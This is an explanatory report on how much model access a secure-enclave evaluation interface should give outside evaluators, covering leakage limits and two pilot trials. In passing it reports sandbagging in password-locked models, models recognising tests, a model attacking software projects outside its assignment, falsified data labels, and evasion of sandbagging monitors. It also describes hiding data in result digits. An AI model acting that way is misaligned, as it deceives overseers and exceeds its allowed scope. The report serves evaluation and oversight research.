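# How much model access an enclave query interface should give evaluators

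## The query interface and what it can expose

In an external evaluation, an outside party tests an AI model it did not build. AI companies increasingly rely on these tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. When the model is proprietary and the test questions are secret, neither side wants to share its material with the other. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, offers a way to run the model and the test together. Each sits in its own compartment, and they communicate through a query interface, which is a fixed set of requests the test may send and replies it may receive.

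The interface can return only the text that the model writes, or it can also return numbers from inside the model. Those numbers can help an evaluator understand the model, but they can also help a competitor copy it.

### One evaluation, two secrets

Suppose a company has trained a model but not yet released it. A government institute has 500 unpublished questions about computer attacks and wants to know how many the model can answer. The company is the model owner and the institute is the evaluator.

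*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what each side has to lose. The owner wants to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. It also has reason to hide the architecture, training methods, sampling procedures and details of its safeguards. The evaluator worries that its questions will end up in the next model's training data, and that a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. And an owner who knows exactly how a test works can design the model to pass it, as Volkswagen did when it fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test.

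The usual arrangement protects only the model's owner. The evaluator sends its questions in plain text to the company's servers through an API, a programming interface for outside users. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has little means of checking. Bucknall and colleagues note that, as a result, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. The worry has some basis. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), whose pilot ran a Google DeepMind model against private safety questions in an enclave.

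Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of an enclave: even the operating system cannot read its memory, nobody can attach debugging tools to it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running, called an attestation. To produce the attestation, the machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the collected hashes with a key rooted in the chip. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. Each party compares the signed hashes with the ones it expects and releases its secrets only if they match. The comparison is most informative when anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues point out, a party learns that some fixed program is running but not which one.

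In the institute's case, the model compartment holds the weights and the company's serving code. The other compartment holds the evaluation harness, which is the institute's code for sending questions and scoring answers. Each side may refuse to let the other read its code, so the interface between the compartments is the natural thing for both to inspect.

Attestation does not remove the need for trust. A matching hash shows which software is running, but someone must still read that software to find out whether it leaks. The weights are data that the software loads, so a hash of the software alone does not show that they belong to the model the company will later sell. Bucknall and colleagues note that an owner may have commercial reasons to test one version and deploy another. Both parties must also trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is closed.

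The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that extract secrets using a device fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better, but this is much less reassuring if the guards work for the other party than if they work for a neutral cloud company. Physical security also cannot prevent every attack, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

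Even with flawless hardware, the question of how wide to make the interface would remain. If the replies it permits carry enough information to reconstruct part of the model, memory encryption will not stop the harness from collecting that information. Replies go first to the harness, inside the enclave, and reach people only through a separate release channel. A wide interface therefore need not expose internal values from the company's model outside the enclave, but it makes the company depend more on that channel.

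### How a language model produces a token

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each incoming token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to combine each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, producing new vectors called activations. The last layer's activation at the final token position is called the final hidden state, and the model uses it to compute scores for the next token.

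Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write that last step as a short formula:

next-token probabilities = softmax(W · g)

Here g is the final hidden state and W is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to one.

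A toy model makes this concrete. Give it a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens, the letters A to D, and ask it a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. Suppose the layers produce the hidden state (2, 1), and the rows of W are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (0.5, −1) for C and (−1, 1) for D. The logit for C is then 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The other numbers follow in the same way:

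| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1.44 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2.44 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | −3.44 |

The serving code now draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks A about 64 times in 100. For a longer answer, it would append the token to the text and repeat the computation for the next one. The same loop produces a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. This text is raw if the company neither summarises nor filters it.

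The log-probability in the last column is the natural logarithm of the probability. An evaluator who receives the log-probability of A can calculate the 0.64 from a single reply. With only sampled letters, the evaluator has to estimate it by asking repeatedly, and the standard error is still about five percentage points after 100 draws.

Sampling controls act after the model computes the logits and before it draws an answer. Temperature, the most common control, divides every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits double and the probability of A rises to 0.86. Steering acts earlier, on the activations. Adding the vector (−1, 1) to the hidden state changes it to (1, 2) and makes B the most likely answer, at 0.57, even though the question is unchanged.

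A gradient measures how quickly a chosen score changes as some number in the computation changes. If the score is the log-probability of A, its gradient with respect to the hidden state is about (0.34, −0.18), so a small increase in the first number raises the score and a small increase in the second lowers it. For example, moving the first number from 2 to 2.1 raises the log-probability from −0.44 to −0.41. The same calculation can continue backwards through the layers to the input, or to the weights.

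Real models do this with far longer vectors. Carlini and colleagues report hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for several versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly published models. For each token such a model generates, an interface that returns full logits exposes 32,000 numbers instead of just the chosen token.

### The widths in order

Interface width means how much the replies reveal about the model's computation and how much of it the requests can change. The table lists interfaces from narrow to wide, and its last column shows what the harness would receive from the toy model.

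| Width | What the harness may send | What the harness receives | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | A prompt | The text the model writes, with the raw chain of thought if the parties agree on it | "A" |
| Sampling controls | A prompt with settings such as temperature, a random seed, the number of samples, or an amount to add to certain tokens' logits | Text drawn under those settings | "A" in about 86 draws out of 100 at temperature 0.5 |
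| Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | A prompt and the tokens of interest | The log-probability of each of those tokens | −0.44 for A |
| Full logits | A prompt | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary | 2, 1, 0, −1 |
| Activations and steering | A prompt, the layer and position to read, and perhaps a vector to add there | Vectors from inside the model, and its output after the addition | (2, 1); adding (−1, 1) makes B likeliest |
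| Gradients | A prompt, a score, and the numbers whose influence on the score the evaluator wants | The rate at which the score changes with each of those numbers | (0.34, −0.18) |

The order is rough because an interface might allow temperature changes without returning log-probabilities, or compute a gradient inside the model compartment and return only one summary figure. An interface can also return more information without accepting more kinds of request, or the reverse. Returning logits shows more of a computation that the model would have performed anyway, whereas steering lets the harness cause a computation that text alone might never produce.

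Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort a similar range into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They argue that deeper access supports more confident evaluations but also raises the risk of leaks. Their grey-box group includes fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning fits the table awkwardly because the model compartment can compute and apply the gradients it needs, so the harness can make a powerful request and may still receive only text.

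### Floors and ceilings

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it hopes to claim. Sampled text is often enough for a lower-bound claim, which holds that the model can do at least a stated thing. If the model answers 300 of the institute's 500 questions correctly, those answers are the evidence, provided that the model had not seen the questions before and nobody tampered with the run. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, regard this kind of success as conclusive, though they warn that a score on a fixed set of questions may transfer poorly to real-world tasks.

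An upper-bound claim is a claim that the model cannot do a specified task, even when pushed. To support it, the evaluator has to treat failure as evidence of inability, but a model might fail for other reasons.

One of them is weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime put the same model inside a better scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Publishing the 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026)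 concludes that companies should publish their capability results as lower bounds and disclose how much effort they put into elicitation.

The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could detect this. A red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three honest models odd habits as decoys. A blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompting and linear probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's activations), but judged only one of the five models correctly. The probes flagged one real sandbagger, but the decoy habits also triggered them. Sandbaggers that had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs were especially hard to detect from text.

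The blue team did a little better once it could train the models, getting two out of five correct. More usefully, training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for an upper-bound claim, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do after a proper attempt to elicit its abilities. The evidence is limited because only one blue team took part, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

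Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal reason for the asymmetry between the two claims. He describes each party by the inputs it can tell apart. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and some finer ones, can ignore the finer ones and answer exactly as a less perceptive model would. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way, so an evaluator that sees the difference can expose this limit by trying both. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a floor on a model's abilities, but they establish a ceiling only if the model is assumed to cooperate.

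The proof covers what a concealing model could do in principle. It does not establish that a real network could compute so perfect an imitation, which seems difficult. Wider access gives the evaluator more ways to catch a concealed ability, but any upper bound on the model's abilities still rests on some assumption about what those methods would miss. Mahran shows, for example, that a probe of the activations cannot prove the absence of a distinction if the probe itself merges the internal states in question.

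An enclave also does nothing to remove evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model must still read the questions that the enclave hides from the company's staff. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's suspicion only when the model writes it down. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without a reasoning stage mentioned the possibility of a test less than 1% of the time.

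A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of how a model tends to behave, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Steering, which adjusts a model's activations, can partly address this problem. In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, which the paper also describes, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then steered it to behave during the test as it did with real users. They could not have done this through an interface that returns only text.

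The institute and the company thus have three questions to answer before they fix the interface:

- What is the least access that makes a given claim credible?
- What does each width reveal about the proprietary model, both to the harness and to the people who eventually see the results?
- How small can the interface be while outsiders can still check that the evaluation ran as claimed?

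## What passes between the compartments and what leaves the enclave

The query interface and the release channel are separate boundaries, so the evaluator's code can work with detailed information about a model while the evaluator's staff learn only a score.

In a classic cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave could settle the question. Both millionaires inspect a small program and send it their balances. The program reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. It receives two full balances but releases only the answer to one yes-or-no question.

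The program must shut down after one run. Otherwise, one millionaire could enter an invented balance of $500 million, learn whether the other had more, and halve the remaining range with each new attempt. About 30 runs would reveal any balance under a billion dollars to the nearest dollar.

The same separation helps the institute and the company. The harness may need log-probabilities for all 500 questions, but the institute's staff may need only the final result.

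### Hiding data in a result

The protection weakens if the harness can control what goes into the released result. The institute wrote the harness, and the company may have agreed not to read it. Suppose the query interface returns activations, and the release channel releases the mean log-probability of the correct answers to six decimal places. The true mean is −0.441507, but the harness reports −0.448192, replacing the last four decimals with 8192, the length of the model's hidden state. Institute staff who know the trick can read off that length, while everyone else sees a plausible result that is wrong by less than 0.01.

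A harness could also hide data in the order of a list, the choice of an error code or the wording of a comment. The company has some chance of spotting this if it can read the harness. Otherwise, it has to limit how much data the released fields can hold.

### How much each message can carry

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The table compares, in bits, the sizes of the messages that might cross the two boundaries. The figures are calculated for an illustrative model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, activations 8,192 numbers long and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each weight, each logit and each number in an activation takes up 16 bits.

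| Message | Calculation | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A score out of 1,000 | log₂ 1,001 | About 10 bits |
| One sampled token | log₂ 100,000 | About 17 bits |
| The full logits for one token | 100,000 × 16 | 1.6 million bits |
| One token's activations at every layer | 8,192 × 80 × 16 | About 10.5 million bits |
| All the weights | 70 billion × 16 | About 1.1 trillion bits |

Suppose the model answers each of the institute's 500 questions with 200 tokens, or 100,000 tokens in total. The harness would receive at most 1.7 million bits from the text. It would receive about a trillion bits from the activations of every layer, nearly as many as the weights contain. But if only the number of correct answers leaves the enclave, people outside receive at most nine bits, whether the harness received text or activations.

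These are upper limits. Ordinary text is predictable and carries much less than 17 bits per token. The logits are also highly redundant, because the model computes all 100,000 of them from the same 8,192 numbers. An attacker can use that redundancy to learn about the model.

A released result can contain no more information about the model than the harness received, and no more than the released fields can hold. The parties can therefore limit a leak at either boundary, as long as no information escapes by another route, such as the timing of messages.

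Counting bits is a good way to protect the weights because there are so many of them. At ten bits per score, a harness built to leak the illustrative model would need more than 100 billion scores to send it out. Smaller secrets are much harder to protect this way. A hidden width of 8,192 fits in 14 bits, and the number of layers fits in seven. If an attacker already knows that the hidden width is a multiple of 128 and no greater than 16,384, only 128 possibilities remain. A single score out of 1,000 can encode which one is correct.

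Such numbers can be commercially valuable. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies often leave architectural details out of their technical reports because of competition. They cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, to which architecture contributes, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The evaluator also has small secrets, such as a question about an undisclosed software flaw, which could be worth more to an attacker than the institute's other 499 questions together.

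### Controls on release

The two parties can place a small release program between the harness and the outside world. They can keep it short enough for both to read in full, even if the harness stays secret. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) takes this approach to a similar problem in online advertising. An untrusted model in a web browser assigns a person to a professional group, and a few hundred lines of reviewed code control the label that advertisers receive.

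The simplest rule for such a program is to release only aggregates. A pass or fail mark for each of the institute's 500 questions could carry 500 bits, compared with nine for the total score. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a related arrangement in a new testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency holds the test data in a closed environment and gives performance measurements to the suppliers of both data and models. Participants there trust the agency instead of an enclave.

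A total score can hide a pattern the institute would want to know about, such as the model failing most of the questions but answering every one about attacks on power stations. The institute could ask for ten category scores, each covering 50 questions, which would release about 57 bits of information.

Losing the transcripts is more serious, because evaluators need them to find errors in the scoring. In automated evaluations, another language model often grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) recommends attention to the "particular limitations" of this method, though it also cites its scale and consistency as strengths. Suppose the model writes a working attack, but the grader marks it as a failure because it does not recognise the format. Someone reading the transcript could correct the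 mark, but someone who receives only the total would take the failure as evidence of inability, a mistake that an upper-bound claim has to avoid.

Errors can also raise a score. An AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, may find the answer key instead of solving the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advises evaluators to search for this kind of cheating. Evaluators have little to search without a record of what the agent did.

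A second program could check the transcripts inside the enclave, but it may miss the same problems as the grader. Or the release program could pick a few transcripts at random for people to read. The release program should make the selection, because the harness could encode a message in which transcripts it picked. Even a randomly chosen transcript of 1,000 tokens can carry about 17,000 bits, and the harness can influence its contents through the prompts it wrote.

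Fixed fields restrict the form of a release. The release program might accept a whole number from 0 to 500, a code for whether the run finished and an identifier for the model version, and reject everything else. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the version identifier could be arbitrary, so that it distinguishes versions without describing them. Fixed fields remove free-text comments, where data is easy to hide, but they also prevent an evaluator from reporting unexpected behavior. If the model ignores its assigned target and attacks the test environment, the institute may learn only that the model failed the question.

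Rounding would have removed the 8192 from the false result above. A log-probability between 0 and −10 has ten million possible values at six decimal places, enough to carry about 23 bits. At two decimal places it has about a thousand, or ten bits. Rounding also hides small differences from the evaluator, such as those between two successive versions of the same model, and it does not stop a harness from falsifying the digits that remain.

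Noise makes those digits less useful to a dishonest harness. In the advertising system, the reviewed code keeps the true value of each field with some probability and otherwise replaces it with another permitted value at random. If a field has C possible values, it can carry at most

log₂ C − H bits

where H is the entropy of the noise, the amount of uncertainty that the random replacement adds. For a pass or fail verdict that the program reverses one time in ten, H is about 0.47, and the capacity falls from one bit to 0.53. The price is that one verdict in ten is wrong.

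Adding noise to a total reduces precision much less. Suppose the model answers 300 of the institute's 500 questions, and the release program adds a random whole number with a standard deviation of five. The field's capacity drops from nine bits to roughly five. The institute's estimate of 60% already has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, because the 500 questions are only a sample of those it might have asked. The noise raises the standard error to 2.4 points.

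The release program must add the noise after the harness has finished, or the harness could remove it. It also must not draw fresh noise when the harness repeats a result, because anyone could then average the noise away. The advertising system avoids this by reusing its original random draw.

Noise strong enough to block all hidden data would also destroy the score, because a harness can send other data in place of the true score. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that strong enough noise reduces the capacity of one class of hidden channel to zero, but that result applies to hidden messages that must pass as ordinary traffic, which a harness's messages need not do.

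A total budget limits what many small releases can reveal together. A score with 1,000 possible values carries about ten bits, so 100 such scores carry about 1,000 bits. The advertising system releases four noisy fields per website at most once a week, and *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* proves that the four fields together carry no more than about 5.3 bits, however malicious the model is. At that rate, the illustrative model's weights would take about four billion years to leave the enclave, but its hidden width would take only three weeks.

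A strict budget discourages reruns. If the institute finds a bug in its harness after the first release, it may have to use part of its remaining budget on a correction. The parties could reserve some of the budget for corrections, but the company would then have to treat the reserve as information that may leak.

Human review is most useful for material that does not fit into fixed fields, such as a transcript of unexpected behaviour, but choosing the reviewer is difficult. The company's staff would learn the institute's questions by reading the transcript, and if the institute's staff read it, the information has already left the enclave. A neutral reviewer avoids both problems, but only if both sides trust that person. Even a careful reviewer could miss information hidden in a number, because they would have no particular reason to suspect the last four digits of −0.448192.

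Delaying a result makes the information it leaks less valuable without reducing the amount that leaks. If a company's competitors learn its model's hidden width a year late, the company has probably lost less, because model designs improve quickly. But the institute wants to know whether the model is safe before the company releases it, and a result delayed by a year would come too late for that decision.

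A rounded total from a fixed field may be enough to support a lower-bound claim if the scoring method is well tested, but the evaluator has a strong reason to ask for transcripts when the claim is an upper bound.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a small trial in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and staff from Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclave for an AI evaluation involving two organisations. The H100 is an AI processor that can keep its computations confidential. The trial paired it with a server on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and AMD's SEV-SNP technology protected the server's memory.

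Both sides used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's proprietary models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential test.

Each organisation set up its own server with OpenMined's PySyft software and uploaded its material along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code that would run, and checked the attestation. The enclave received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the evaluation and sent the results only to the researcher who had started it. It then shut down and erased what remained.

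Getting people to agree took much longer than the computation. With everyone on a call, writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer, execution and delivery of results. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) say only that the run took "under two hours".

Beers and Toner also explain that Anthropic saw the harness, the code that fed questions to the model, but not the questions. Seeing the code gave Anthropic more protection against an evaluator misrepresenting what the harness did than it would have if the harness were secret. OpenMined was still developing a way for evaluators to hide their code.

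The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This was harmless for a public model, but the same access would have revealed a proprietary model's hidden width before the harness sent any questions. OpenMined's team listed this as a problem to solve, along with scaling the system to clusters of processors, where the timing of communication might reveal information.

In OpenMined's projects up to that point, the model owner could also refuse any question. An enclave can enforce an agreement between an evaluator and a company, but it cannot make the company agree to a difficult test. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may have to require companies to accept important research.

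### The 2026 trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The next trial used real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts.

In one evaluation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

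The enclave for the AVERI run was a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and 80 gigabytes of processor memory. Intel's TDX encrypted the main memory. Google's serving software ran the model inside the enclave, while PySyft managed the submission and approval of code. Trask and colleagues reported a computing overhead of less than 5% and found, as in 2024, that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

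The general diagram of the method shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. In the AVERI run, however, AVERI decrypted the prompts and the model's outputs, and its staff judged the outputs. Text therefore left the enclave, but it reached people only on the evaluator's side. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

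This was a reasonable choice for AVERI, whose staff could read every answer and correct any mistake in judging it. It probably did Google little harm, since the public could already obtain text from this model. Sharing the same material from an unreleased model could be more sensitive. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with a set of specially tuned safety models. Running those graders inside the enclave would have allowed AVERI to release only the grades, but its staff could not then have checked the grades by reading the answers.

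Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts or the model's scores, so the trial is mainly evidence that two organisations can complete such an evaluation. The trial did not combine a narrow release channel with a wide query interface, so it provides no evidence that the channel can contain the interface.

AVERI's prompts were also not fully protected. Trask and colleagues had planned to let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts called only approved functions that could not send data out. But Gemini's serving code included proprietary functions that the team could not replace without a large engineering effort, so some of the code was neither inspected nor checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

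An outsider also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer do not collude. In this trial the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI had to place considerable trust in the company it was hiding its prompts from.

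## Sampled text and control over sampling

AVERI tested Gemini by sending prompts and reading the answers, and many evaluations need no more access than that. For a benchmark with known answers, the harness sends each question, compares the reply with the answer key and counts the matches.

Text is also enough for tasks that take many steps. The harness can run each command the model writes and send back the output, or a second model can simulate the output. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) took the second approach when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated security challenges, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

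A model that simulates tools would also have to run inside the enclave, because it reads the evaluator's questions. With access to the text, people can also grade the answers, as AVERI's staff did.

### The error in a score

Suppose the institute uses 200 of its questions and the model answers 10% of them correctly. If the questions are independent samples of a larger set that the institute might have asked, the standard error of the score is

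√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 6% to 14%. If the company's next model scores 13%, it may be no better.

Questions are often related, for example when ten of them concern the same piece of software. A model that understands the software may answer all ten, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on two popular benchmarks, standard errors that allow for such clusters could be more than three times as large as the simple ones. Tripling the 2.1-point error would make it about 6 points, and the institute could then not rule out a true rate of 20%.

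The simple formula also fails for small tests and extreme scores. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions. If the model gets every question wrong, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the institute had proved that the model could never succeed.

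A model that succeeds in 1.5% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row. An attacker who can make 100 attempts with that model has a 78% chance of at least one success. An evaluator making an upper-bound claim therefore has to decide how many attempts a real attacker would make.

### Counting repeated attempts

The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The harness could make exactly k attempts at each question and record whether any succeeded, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the measure for testing programming ability, makes a larger number of attempts, n, and counts the correct ones, c. For each question it then calculates

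pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The score for the whole test is the average over its questions.

Suppose the model solves a question in two of ten attempts, and the institute wants pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Using the observed success rate of 20% to calculate 1 − 0.8³ gives a lower figure, 0.49, and the 2021 paper shows that this method underestimates pass@k on average.

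The number of attempts can change which of two models looks more capable. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. The second is ahead from 11 attempts onwards, and after 100 it averages 99.8%, against 70% for the first, because the first rarely solves its hardest problem. An institute that allowed only one attempt per problem would misjudge which model poses the greater risk if attackers could make 100.

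Pass@k suits tasks in which a wrong attempt has few consequences and a right one is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a test server. It is not very informative for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses enough times will pick the right answer.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. If the serving code stores its first reply and returns it ten times, the harness has one attempt and nine copies. Reusing a random seed can have the same effect. The institute should ask for a guarantee that each sample is a fresh draw and check for suspicious duplicates.

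More samples per question do not always make the overall score more precise. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each question, ten attempts at each of the 200 questions reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to 0.7. But if the model always solves 20 of the questions and never solves the other 180, the extra attempts leave the standard error unchanged, and only more questions would reduce it.

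### Removing refusals, filters and instructions

A larger sample cannot correct for a model that can do a task but declines to. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous ability that a test misses. Several changes can prevent false negatives even if the interface still returns only text.

The company can supply a variant without refusal training, often called a helpful-only model. If the ordinary model refuses to write an attack, the institute learns little about whether the model could have written one. Testing the variant answers that question more directly. The institute would still need the ordinary model to measure how the product will respond to customers' requests, because the company will not sell the variant. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that these variants may also reveal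 tendencies, such as seeking power, that safety training suppresses without removing.

Safety filters are separate programs that read prompts and answers and block some of them. When a filter blocks an answer, it looks as if the model failed the task. Turning the filters off prevents this error, and comparing results with and without them shows how much protection they provide. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to circumvent its refusals) without the filters that protect the public product.

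A system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, can also cause a false negative. If the company uses it to bar the model from discussing software flaws, the model may fail the institute's questions because it is following that instruction. An evaluator who can replace the system prompt can test for this. For claims about the finished product, the evaluator should also run the test with the original prompt.

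These changes reveal few technical details, but they carry other risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a real cyberattack, and that the weaknesses an evaluator finds in a filter would help others bypass it. The enclave reduces both dangers if only scores leave it, because any attack the model writes for the harness stays inside.

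### Reading the chain of thought

If a model works out the right answer in its chain of thought and then gives a wrong one, an evaluator who sees only the answer records a failure. The raw chain of thought reveals the sandbagging, but a summary might leave out the sentence that shows it, especially if the company's software is designed to keep summaries short and useful to customers.

The chain of thought can also change what an evaluator concludes from a good result. OpenAI's system card reports an Apollo Research test in which Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

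The formula above gives a standard error of only about 0.04 percentage points for Astra's 0.17% rate. But across its tests, Apollo found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The same results would have looked much more reassuring without the chain of thought. Apollo did not have the chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of an older model, GPT-5.5, which mentioned evaluation in 27.7% of samples.

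However, raw reasoning is becoming less informative. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought, which is how well a reader can tell from it what the model did and why. In these tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer chains of thought, the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol mostly closed, although it remained in two of the test environments.

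Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave the models problems along with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters or avoid certain words. When the chain ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test without being noticed, it evaded monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

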